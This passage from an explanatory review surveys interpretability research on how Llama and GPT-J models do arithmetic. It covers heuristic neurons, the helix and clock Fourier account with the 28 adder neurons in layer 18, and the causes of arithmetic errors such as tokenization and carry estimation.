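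If the model combines many partial rules, it could get a problem wrong because too few rules cover it. Nikankin and colleagues checked this on 50 problems that Llama-3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more neurons with matching rules on average, so a shortage of rules did not explain the errors.

Nikankin and colleagues then considered whether the matching neurons raise the right answer's logit too little. A neuron for even first operands might be inactive on 226 - 68 although 226 is even, or its down vector might give 158 a low logit. They multiplied each matching neuron's activation by the logit its down vector gives the right answer, and added up the products. The total was slightly higher for problems the model answered correctly. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its rules do not raise the right token's logit enough.

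This is weak evidence for an explanation of errors. The difference was small, the sample was 100 problems, and Nikankin and colleagues measured only the total push toward the right answer. The model makes a mistake when another token ends up with a higher logit, so the pushes toward rival tokens matter as much. For example, the model fails if the right token gains 10 and a rival gains 11, but succeeds if they gain 8 and 6.

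This account leads Nikankin and colleagues to doubt that steering can replace changes to training and architecture, and the training results add to that doubt. Models seem to learn simple rules early and reinforce them, which may lock in a strategy that never becomes fully general. The researchers leave open whether regularisation, a family of training methods that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely, would help.

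They didn't try to repair anything in their experiments, so this remains an inference, and their failure analysis partly supports the opposite conclusion. If the neurons for a failed problem exist but have too little effect, strengthening them is the obvious thing to try. However, it is hard to choose which ones. Anyone can see from the prompt that a rule for even first operands applies to 226 - 68, but only someone who already knows the answer can tell that the rule for results between 150 and 180 applies. Du and colleagues later steered sums toward particular digits, but they chose the digits themselves.

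### How much a label proves

The most obvious objection to the 91% figure is that people wrote the list of rules. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a method that finds the categories without human bias. The ranges on the list also have fixed boundaries, so a neuron that responds to second operands from 105 to 205 gets the label 100 to 200. Neuron 4,942, one of their examples, responds to a band of remainders that repeats every 50 numbers, but the modulo rules don't include 50. Repeating patterns like this are central to the rival view that the model encodes numbers as angles.

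The 60% threshold is also easier to reach by chance for some rules than for others. About one subtraction in ten has a result ending in 8, so a neuron that reaches 60% on that rule is far above chance. For the rule "the result is even", chance alone gives about 50% on addition. On multiplication, roughly three quarters of the products in the tested range are even, so an unrelated neuron could pass the threshold. Neuron 12,521 in layer 21, for instance, is labeled "even result" for multiplication, yet 171 and 169 are among its strongest tokens. Its other label, results from 150 to 180, describes those tokens much better.

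There is no independent record of which neurons follow which rules, so Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% threshold by estimating by hand how many false and missed matches each threshold would produce. Applying the same threshold to randomly chosen neurons would show how many labels arise by chance. Until that is done, narrow labels such as "divisible by 13" deserve more trust than the overall figure of 91%.

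Du and colleagues got a very different figure for addition in Llama-3-8B. When they applied the matching method to their 320 top neurons, only 66 (21%) matched any rule. They concluded that looking only at the problems that activate a neuron most gives an incomplete picture. But the two figures come from different tests. Du and colleagues used just 30 rules, one for each digit in the ones, tens and hundreds place of the result, which leaves out every range rule, every rule about an operand and nearly all the modulo rules. They also used operands up to 999 and selected neurons differently, and they describe the matching as using only activations, not the logits of the down vector.

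Another of their results fits less well with the idea of one neuron per rule. They trained a small linear classifier on the activations of all 320 neurons, and it identified the result's digit in each place more than 90% of the time. The neurons therefore carry precise information about each digit as a group, although few of them individually pass the test for a digit rule. Much of that information may be spread over neurons whose activation grids don't resemble any simple rule.

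Naganna and colleagues applied the original list and threshold to the neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for the same problems whether they are written in symbols, Python code or words. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, between 94% and 100% of these shared neurons received a label in all three formats. For sums written in symbols, about four in five labels concerned the result and the rest the operands. So the labelling works for a second group of researchers, but they used the same list, so their results cannot resolve the objection about human categories.

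The labels were less stable than that suggests. Naganna and colleagues grouped the rules into families, such as "result range" or "operand modulo", and compared the families assigned to each neuron in the three formats. The families for any two formats overlapped by 75% on average (intersection over union), well above chance. But only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and 20% to 25% for the other operators. Some of these changes may come from neurons close to the threshold that fall on different sides of it in different formats. Even so, it is risky to treat a label as a fixed description of what a neuron does.

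### Rules as parts of digit circuits

The rules might also be organised by digit position. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons that compute the ones, tens and hundreds digits in Llama-3-8B. They used three-digit additions and subtractions without carries, each preceded by one solved example. For every neuron, they measured how well its activation distinguishes the digit sums at one position. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both have 7 + 1 in the ones place, so a neuron that computes the ones digit should have similar activations on both.

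They then ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the ones-digit neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the last digit, the model should now answer 573. For addition, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 51% of the time for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. For subtraction, the rates were 49%, 19.5% and 51%.

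Baeumel and colleagues inspected the 20 neurons with the highest scores in each group and layer. Many followed rules like those Nikankin and colleagues described, and the rule usually matched the group's digit. For example, a neuron for even results (layer 19, neuron 136) belonged to the ones-digit group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 (layer 23, neuron 2,705) belonged to the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that rule-following neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, and that arithmetic is more organised than the word "bag" implies.

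This would explain some of the rules well, but others fit poorly. Whether a number is divisible by 13 depends on all its digits, so neuron 9,988 cannot belong to one digit position, although its label comes from multiplication, which Baeumel and colleagues did not study. On average, about 60% of a layer's neurons belonged to a digit group, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.4% per layer. Swapping so many activations makes it easier to change the answer, but it does not explain why the change is mostly confined to one digit.

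The digit groups also leave carries unexplained. Baeumel and colleagues took the ones-digit activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries into the tens, and put them into 347 + 231. The answer that gained most was 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, and 582 gained much less. The ones-digit group therefore does not do column addition by itself, and some other part of the model must handle carries. Each digit's group could still contain a collection of rules, so these results refine the account of Nikankin and colleagues more than they refute it.

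### Shortcuts in long multiplication

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, without examining neurons. In a paper that appeared in a journal in 2026, they argue that language models learn shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit, starting with the simplest. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B further on multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers, with spaces between the digits so that the models read and wrote each digit as a separate token.

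Accuracy followed a U shape across the digits of the answer, with more than 95% for the first and last digits but only around 10% in the middle for the longer problems. To explain this, Deng and colleagues tested each possible shortcut that uses only a few input digits. They set the other digits to zero, multiplied, and counted how often the chosen output digit came out right. The last digit depends on only two input digits. In 27 × 38, for example, the product 7 × 8 = 56 fixes the final 6. The leading digits of the two numbers also closely constrain the first digit of the answer. But the 7 in 48 × 39 = 1,872 depends on 8 × 3, on 4 × 9 and on the carry from 8 × 9, so every shortcut that uses few digits does badly on the middle digits.

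Two common kinds of rule in Llama-3-8B match the easy ends of the U. Range rules narrow down the leading digits, and modulo or pattern rules determine the last one. Deng and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on a false multiplication, in which every answer is the true product times 2, 4 or 8. The model learned it with an accuracy within about four percentage points of its accuracy on real multiplication. They take this as a sign that the model fits mappings between symbols and has no special grasp of what multiplication means.

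Neither result shows whether the model follows an algorithm. The middle digits of a long product need the most partial products and carries under the schoolbook method, so a model that applied that method imperfectly would also make most of its mistakes there. A model that could truly multiply might learn the extra factor of 4 just as easily. The experiments also involve extra training, longer numbers and single-digit tokens, so they support the general idea of learned shortcuts but do not test the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B.

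## The view that the neurons calculate with angles

Some arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B respond in a repeating pattern. Neuron 4,942's response depends on a number's remainder after division by 50, so it responds the same way to 68, 118 and 168. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Feucht and colleagues, think this kind of repetition is key to how a model adds. They propose that the model represents each number as a set of angles, adds the angles, and converts the result back into a number.

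### Adding by turning

On a dial with ten evenly spaced marks, the number n sits at the angle 360° × n / 10, so 7, 17 and 27 all sit at 252°, and the angle gives the last digit. A dial with two marks separates even numbers from odd ones, and a dial with 100 marks gives the last two digits. The number of marks is called the period. A model can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, each along its own direction in the residual stream. This pair is called a Fourier feature.

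The angle grows in proportion to the number, so the angle of a + b is the angle of a plus the angle of b, and full turns drop out. For 18 + 4 this gives:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Sum, less full turns | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 ... |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32 ... |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62 ... |

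The circles with periods 50 and 100 then separate 22 from 2, 42 and 62. This calculation has no separate step for carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the longer circles include the carry automatically.

A network holds cosines and sines rather than angles, so it needs the school formulas for adding angles:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A cos B - sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
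```

Each term multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other, which a weighted sum of inputs cannot do. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) contrasts this "clock" method with a "pizza" method, in which some small networks add the two arrows on the circle. The combined arrow points halfway between them, so the network still has to double that arrow's angle.

A circle with period 100 could in principle tell all numbers below 100 apart, so the shorter circles look redundant. They matter because neighbouring numbers on the long circle are only 3.6° apart. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on a small transformer that learns modular multiplication, gives the formula for how such a network scores a candidate answer c:

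```
logit(c) ≈ sum over periods T of  A_T × cos(360° × (a + b - c) / T)
```

A_T is the strength of the circle with period T. Every cosine is 1 at the right answer, which is 22 here. With only the period-100 circle at strength 1, 22 scores 1 and 23 scores 0.998, so a little noise would be enough to put 23 ahead. With periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at strength 1, 22 scores 6, 23 scores about 3.1, and no other number below 100 scores more than 3.5. But 122 also scores 6, because it sits at the same angle as 22 on all six circles.

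Kantamneni and Tegmark compared this with the alternative that GPT-J uses a number line. A straight line fitted GPT-J's internal vectors for 0 to 99 very closely (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers by their positions on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself gets more than 80% of them right.

### Periods in the number vectors

Repeating patterns in the vectors for numbers are easy to find and prove little by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly those vectors repeat at each period and found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including Llama-3. They found the same peaks in word vectors that predate language models, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

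Fu and colleagues trained small models of different designs on the same 10 billion tokens. A transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, both developed the peaks, and the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger. But a linear classifier reading a number's last digit scored 85 on the transformer's vectors, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, but no better than chance on the LSTM's. They also proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a readout. Peaks in the spectrum therefore don't show that a model can use the angles, so the claim that Llama-3 calculates with them depends on readouts and interventions.

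In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) trained a probe for each digit that maps Llama-3-8B's vector for a number to a point on a circle. They tested the probes on numbers up to 2,000 that the probes had not seen. Averaged over the layers from 3 upwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in base 10 and 67% in base 5. In every other base from 2 to 14, accuracy was at most 16%. A probe that placed the whole value on a single circle with 2,000 marks was right less than 1% of the time.

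To check whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated the point for one digit by 180° at layer 3. Rotating the point for the tens digit should change 7 to 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar edit along a straight number line succeeded less than 1% of the time. So the digit circles affect the answer, but the model usually still has the old number in some other form. Circles with longer periods could be part of the reason, since Levy and Geva changed only one digit and left any period-100 circle alone.

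### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the circles with a line. In GPT-J, the vector for a number from 0 to 99 also moves steadily in one direction as the number grows, and a circle stretched along a line is a helix. Their formula for the vector of a number a is

```
helix(a) = C × B(a)
B(a) = [ a,
         cos(2πa/2),   sin(2πa/2),
         cos(2πa/5),   sin(2πa/5),
         cos(2πa/10),  sin(2πa/10),
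         cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]
```

B(a) is a list of nine values, and C is a table of fitted weights that turns them into a vector as wide as the residual stream. (For whole numbers the sine with period 2 is always zero, so only eight values do any work.)

To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a sum whose first number was not a, replaced that number's vector with the helix vector for a, and measured how far the logit of a + b rose. At the best layer, the model's own vector for a raised the logit by 8.34, and the helix vector raised it by 7.21. The nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's nine free columns alone do not explain its result. The helix did worse than the nine directions on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a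 small equation, so GPT-J probably holds information about numbers that addition does not need.

The procedure they propose has four steps, with layers for GPT-J, which has 28:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
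4. Feedforward layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits for number tokens.

They call this the Clock algorithm, after a method that Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Most of the detailed evidence for it comes from GPT-J:

| Finding | GPT-J | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a + b, numbers 0–99 | 80.5% | 98.0% |
| The helix for a, at a's own position, affects the answer | yes | yes |
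| The helix for a + b fits the last position | closely | less well |
| Roles of single heads, layers and neurons | measured | not measured |

Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the 4,587 most influential neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and held the others at their averages. The model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They then described the input to each of the 4,587 neurons as a sum of a few waves in a, b and a + b. Using these descriptions in place of the real inputs preserved about three quarters of the accuracy. The inputs depended mainly on a and b separately up to layer 18, and on a + b from layer 19, which matches steps 3 and 4.

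The evidence is weakest for step 3. They suspect that GPT-J uses the angle formulas above but could not isolate that calculation in the model. They also think Llama-3.1-8B probably runs a modified algorithm, and suggest that its gated neurons are the reason. But a gated neuron computes a product, which the angle formulas require, so gates could just as well make the clock easier to implement.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

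Feucht and colleagues looked for that missing step in Llama-3.1-8B. They started with questions about cyclic concepts, such as "What month is six months after August?", and asked whether the model finds the answer by rotating around a circle of twelve months. They compared these with questions about weekdays and hours and with plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

To locate each quantity they used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which few directions in the residual stream hold it. Suppose the quantity is the sum. The procedure takes two prompts, 6 + 8 and 21 + 17, and copies only the part of the residual stream that lies along the chosen directions from the first run into the second. If those directions hold the sum, the model should now answer 14. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the directions until the swap gives the predicted answer as often as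 possible. With h the vector in the run they change, h' the vector in the other run, and R the chosen directions, the swap is

```
h_new = h + R (Rᵀh' - Rᵀh)
```

Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task and tested on 512 others, at the last position before and after every feedforward layer. Just after the feedforward layer in layer 18, a set of 16 directions held the sum, and swapping it gave the predicted answer for 96.6% of the test pairs in plain addition. Just before that feedforward layer, the two inputs were still separate in the cyclic tasks, where swapping one of them worked in 93% to 99% of cases. In plain addition, swapping one input worked in only 62% to 64% of cases, so the model may already have begun to mix the two numbers.

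The next step was to find which neurons write the sum. The write score measures how much of a neuron's down vector d lies within the directions that hold the sum:

```
write score = length of the part of d inside those directions / length of d
```

A score of 1 means that the neuron writes only to the subspace, and 0 means that it writes nothing to it. A random vector would score about 0.06, because the subspace has only 16 of the 4,096 dimensions. Feucht and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 by eye, from a plot in which only a few neurons stood out. In plain addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons (about 0.2%) passed. A neuron at the threshold has only 16% of its output vector's squared length inside the subspace, so some of the 28 may also write other things.

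They then tested the 28 neurons by zeroing them, by zeroing the other 14,308 neurons in layer 18 instead, and by reversing the signs of the 28 neurons' activations. They did not modify any other layer.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
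| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

The last intervention fits the angle account well. Reversing an arrow on a circle turns it by 180°, so on the period-10 circle a sum ending in 2 appears to end in 7. Reversal therefore supplies wrong information where zeroing only removes it, and accuracy falls further. The table has no control with equally active neurons, and neither do the deletions by Du and colleagues. Without the 28 neurons, the model still answers one sum in four correctly, about 50 times the chance rate, so it has some other way to obtain part of the answer.

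### How the neurons share the work

The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all sums with the same result, and the averages rose and fell with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They also trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. Each neuron's down vector pointed along the probes for its own period. Down vectors from different groups were at right angles to each other, so each group can change the sine and cosine for its own period without changing the others.

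According to *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that feedforward layers used long periods to estimate the size of an answer, while attention layers used short periods to find its remainder. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, a single feedforward layer does both.

Two neurons make up the period-2 group. Neuron 10,297 responds when one number is even and the other odd, so that the sum is odd, and neuron 1,712 responds to two even numbers. Their down vectors are nearly identical within the sum directions, but neuron 1,712's activation is always negative, so their outputs there point in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only this pair, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. This matches the scoring formula's prediction that the pair sharpens the answer.

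In a split neuron, the gate and up vectors respond to different inputs. In the hours task, the gate of neuron 8,887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up vector responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product of the two responses is large for six hours after 15:00 and small if either condition fails. In a mixed neuron, such as 8,409, both vectors respond to both inputs. By the paper's criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons are split in the hours task. In plain addition all 28 are mixed, which fits with the two numbers being hard to separate before layer 18.

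It takes a group of neurons to add two angles. Each neuron responds to some combinations of remainders and adds an arrow to its circle, always in the same direction but with varying length. The group's arrows add up to one that points near the right angle. Feucht and colleagues plotted this for "four hours after 18:00", the sum worked out above. For periods 5, 10 and 20, the combined arrows pointed at roughly 144°, 72° and 36°, the angles for 22 on those circles.

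The group for long periods is probably incomplete. When only the 28 remained, most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, and a threshold chosen by eye could easily have excluded neurons with a period of 50 or 100.

### One adder for numbers, months and hours

In the months, weekdays and hours tasks, 16, 15 and 26 neurons respectively pass the threshold, and all but one of these are among the 28. The model therefore computes an ordinary sum first, rather than rotating around a circle of twelve months. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and maps 14 to February in later layers.

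Swaps between tasks support this view. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum directions from "six months after August" into a plain addition, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such swaps from months, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never named a month. Circles with periods up to 100 would explain the extra 100, since 14 and 114 have the same angles on all of them.

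Weekdays fit this view less well. Swaps from weekdays work only if Monday counts as 5, but steering works best if Saturday counts as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

Their strongest claim is that the circles cause the answer, and they tested it by steering. To push the model toward a target sum n', they reset its reading on each circle:

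```
new (cos, sin) reading = α × r × (cos θ, sin θ),   θ = 360° × n' / T
```

Here r is the distance of the original reading from the centre of the circle, and α multiplies it. Although the probes came only from plain addition, steering with them moved the answers in all four tasks toward the target, for example from July to June when the target was 6. This took α = 10, ten times the natural radius, and the results varied by prompt. Steering mostly failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January".

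Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the code, gives the same caution in its plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. In a footnote on the steering, it describes the story as "compelling, but incomplete". Intervening at ten times the natural strength shows that later layers respond to these directions, but not that the circles alone determine the answer at ordinary strength. The swaps between tasks are better evidence on that point because they use values the model produced itself.

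In a later paper, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found some of the same neurons with a different method. They ranked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by a gradient estimate of their influence, without looking for any subspace, and the top 40 for addition prompts included 17 of the 28. They also searched ten million ordinary text passages for neurons that are repeatedly influential together, and found a group of eight in layers 18 and 19 that acts on sums in running text. Zeroing this group changed the continuation of "43 active cases (40 at the border and" from "three" to "four". The paper shares three authors with the one by Feucht and colleagues, so it is useful support from a different method but not an independent check.

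### Digits or angles

The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B are in the same part of the network. The ones group fits the angle view easily, because a last digit is a position on the period-10 circle. The tens group is harder to reconcile with it, because a tens digit stays at 2 from 20 to 29 and then jumps to 3, while the period-100 angle moves by 3.6° with every number. Adding digits also requires a separate carry, unlike adding period-100 angles.

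Tests of carries support the view that the neurons calculate with digits rather than angles. Besides swapping ones-digit neurons, which left the tens digit unchanged, Baeumel and colleagues moved the tens-digit activations from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578. This boosted the answer 528, which has the new tens digit and no carry, far more than 628, which also has a carry into the hundreds.

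They tracked the eight answers that can be made by mixing the digits of the two results. When they swapped the ones group in additions, the original answer lost about 79 percentage points of probability and the other seven gained about 49 between them, so some 30 points went to numbers outside the eight. The angle account predicts where part of those 30 points should go. Suppose the original result is 571 and the swapped-in result is 239. Swapping the ones digit would give 579. If only the short circles changed, the long ones would still point to about 571, so the answer would be 569, the closest number ending in 9. Counting answers like 569 would directly test the two descriptions against each other.

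Yan found that in three-digit sums, edits in layers 17 and up can change a single digit of Llama-3-8B's answer. For example, subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the one for 5 changes 423 to 453. But tens-digit directions learned from sums with a given hundreds digit fail on sums with a different one, and ones-digit directions fail when the tens digit changes. Applying a rotation learned from the data makes the directions work again, while a random rotation does not.

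The circles roughly predict this for the ones digits. Raising the tens digit by one turns the period-100 circle by 36°, the period-50 circle by 72° and the period-20 circle by 180°, and doesn't turn the circles with shorter periods. The circles don't predict it for the tens digits, because adding 100 to a number leaves its angle on every one of these circles unchanged. If the model calculates three-digit sums with angles alone, it must also use periods longer than 100. Yan fitted general rotations and did not measure periods, so the match for the ones digits is inferred from the geometry.

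### How far this conflicts with separate rules

For a single neuron, the two accounts often describe the same thing. A rule such as "the result is divisible by 5" corresponds to one point on the period-5 circle. The band of remainders that activates neuron 4,942 is an arc from 36° to 180° on the period-50 circle. Neuron 8,887 would also count as a heuristic neuron, with one modulo rule for each input.

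Some rules are hard to translate into angles. Neuron 12,439 favours subtraction results from 150 to 180, but a neuron that followed only the period-100 circle would respond equally to 50 to 80 and 250 to 280. It must use a longer period, the straight part of the helix, or something else. The rule "divisible by 13" matches none of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but that label comes from multiplication, which the evidence for angles in Llama barely covers.

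The counts of 28 and 3,200 neurons differ because the experiments tested different parts of the process. Feucht and colleagues kept 28 neurons in one layer, silenced the rest of that layer, and left the other 31 layers intact, so the 28 only had to compute the sum. Nikankin and colleagues restricted 16 layers at once to 200 neurons each, so their neurons had to handle every step from reading the numbers to choosing a token. After computing the sum, the model must still turn the circles into a logit for "22", which took nine more layers in GPT-J. The core of the calculation may need fewer than 200 neurons per layer. When Naganna and colleagues compared the neurons for symbols, code and word problems in Llama-3-8B, the overlap was greatest at 50 to 100 per layer and fell as they included more.

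The accounts do disagree about whether the neurons' effects are coordinated. In a bag of rules, each neuron promotes tokens independently. In the angle account, the neurons of a group write onto a shared circle, and only their combined vector has a meaning. The evidence for coordination is good in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the groups match the circles they write to and the sums they produce carry over to months and hours. Removing neurons there also does more concentrated damage. Removing one rule's neurons in Llama-3-8B left 56% of the affected additions correct, while removing the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B left 24% of all additions correct. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and number ranges and removed different numbers of neurons.

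Most plausibly, the model forms the sum on circles in the middle layers, and many of the rule-like neurons after them convert it into tokens. A direct check would be to rank the 28 neurons by the patching effect that Nikankin and colleagues used, in the same model, and see whether they come near the top. Layer 18 is also the natural place to install a substitute for the 28 neurons, but there is evidence for a single adder only for sums up to 200. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their helix works nearly as well for subtracting 23 in GPT-J as for addition, and rotating in the opposite direction would be enough to subtract. No experiment on layer 18 tested whether Llama does this for 226 - 68.

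## Which arithmetic errors arise in these neurons

Changing an arithmetic neuron properly fixes an error only if the error starts at that neuron. If attention brings the wrong digits to the last position, the neurons there may process them correctly and still produce a wrong answer. An edit that compensates for the bad input on one problem would make the model worse at other problems where the input was correct.

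The errors that researchers have described start at four different points. The wrong answers in this table are invented illustrations.

| What goes wrong | Example | Where the error starts |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons raise the right token's logit too little | 226 - 68 = 157 | the arithmetic neurons at the last position |
| The model writes the leading digits without knowing the carry | 706,999,999 + 1 = 706,999,999 | information about later digits, which is missing or too imprecise |
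| The model lines up the digits wrongly | 706,999,999 + 1 = 806,999,999 | the tokens and the attention heads that read them |
| The model finds the right sum but converts it wrongly | twenty months after October = May | the layers after the sum |

### Errors in short problems

Llama-3 writes answers up to 999 as a single token, so it chooses all the digits at once. Yan found errors in only about one in a hundred additions. Llama-3-8B fails far more often at multiplication, which leaves more to repair. Nikankin and colleagues attribute errors in short problems to neurons that promote the correct token too weakly, but their evidence is rather thin.

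The late neurons may raise the correct answer's logit too little for two reasons, which need different repairs. They may respond to the right sum but have too small an output, in which case a researcher could scale them up. Or the sum they receive may be imprecise, somewhere between 157 and 159, so they raise the logits of all three tokens. Scaling them up would then strengthen the wrong answers too, so the repair is needed in the layers that compute the sum.

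Patterns in the wrong answers can help tell these cases apart, but they differ between models. *Close enough?* tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to three digits by four. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit differed from the right one by an even number 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random guesses. The model seems to track whether the digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the digit itself. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller relative of the 8B models, scored 45.2% on the same measure, about chance, and solved only 25% of the problems. Qwen's pattern therefore can't be assumed to carry over to Llama.

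### A right sum and a wrong month

Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answers the question "What month is twenty months after October?", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum directions from wrongly answered month questions into plain additions, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. Such swaps succeed about as often in general, so the remaining 37% may reflect the limits of the method as much as wrong sums. Most of these errors probably start after layer 18, when the model has to turn the sum into a month. If so, editing the 28 addition neurons would not address their cause.

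*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) studied the same task with offsets of up to 95 months. Llama-3.1-8B answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all questions. Training a small set of added weights to move the month and the offset closer to their ideal points on the circles raised accuracy to 73.3%, without showing the model any right answers.

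When Todd and colleagues copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy barely changed, at 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The training must therefore have changed something besides the circles it targeted, and that change explains more of the errors than the blurred circles do.

### Why numbers above 999 are harder

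Llama-3's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so what a token is worth depends on how many digits follow it. According to *IGC*, this makes place values much harder for the model to learn. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested sums such as 3790206 + 6739555 with both possible groupings:

```
from the left:   379|020|6  +  673|955|5  =  105|297|61
from the right:  3|790|206  +  6|739|555  =  10|529|761
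```

Grouping digits from the right makes each answer token the sum of two operand tokens, plus any carry. For example, 206 + 555 gives the token 761, and 790 + 739 = 1,529 gives the token 529 and a carry of 1. Grouping from the left breaks this match whenever the answer has more digits than the operands. For example, 379 + 673 = 1,052, but the first answer token is 105 and the next begins with 2. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singh and Strouse found GPT-4 to be more accurate when separators force grouping from the right.

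The order of writing causes a separate difficulty. Take a carry that runs through the whole number:

```
706|999|999  +  1  =  707|000|000
```

When adding 1 to 706,999,999 on paper, the carry starts at the last digit and moves left, but the model has to write 707 first. By then it must have matched the 1 to the last of the nine digits, found that the last three-digit group overflows, and found that the middle group is all nines and so passes the carry on. If the first number ended in 8 instead of 9, the right first token would be 706. Once the model has written 706 in the original problem, the closest answer it can still reach is 706,999,999. It could avoid this by writing out its steps from right to left, but then it would no longer be doing the sum in one pass.

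### Guessing the carry

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models estimate the carry into each column from only the next column to the right. This works for 147 + 293, because the middle digits add up to 13 and the hundreds get a carry whatever the last digits are. In 147 + 255 the middle digits add up to 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the last column. A model following this rule would have to guess, and half the time it would write 3 instead of 4 as the hundreds digit.

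They tested the rule on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. Both models got the first digit wrong mainly when the middle digits added to 9. According to the paper, the rule predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit of a two-number sum. Gemma reached 97.1% without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, while Mistral reached 94.6% and 97.5%.

The match is less exact than it looks because the prediction treats all 19 possible column sums, 0 to 18, as equally common, when ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. A model that followed the rule and guessed on those pairs would be right 95% of the time, and Gemma does better than that.

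Models guess more often when they add more numbers. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the rule fails whenever the column's digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time. Accuracy at adding three-digit numbers fell steeply in Mistral, Gemma and Llama-3-8B as the number of operands rose from two to eleven.

Llama-3 groups digits into three-digit tokens, so testing the rule on it requires longer numbers. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. It handled sums without carries and sums where the carry into the first token came from the neighbouring column. Accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply in problems such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts one column further back and passes through a column whose digits add up to 9. The test used only 100 problems of each kind,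 but accuracy dropped where the rule predicts.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different explanation. They suggest that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down:

```
Φ = r1/10 + r2/100 + r3/1000 + ...
```

Here r1 is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r2 the sum two columns to the right, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate is slightly too low, say 0.98, it rounds down to 0 and the answer is 100 too small. Errors should therefore cluster where Φ is close to a whole number.

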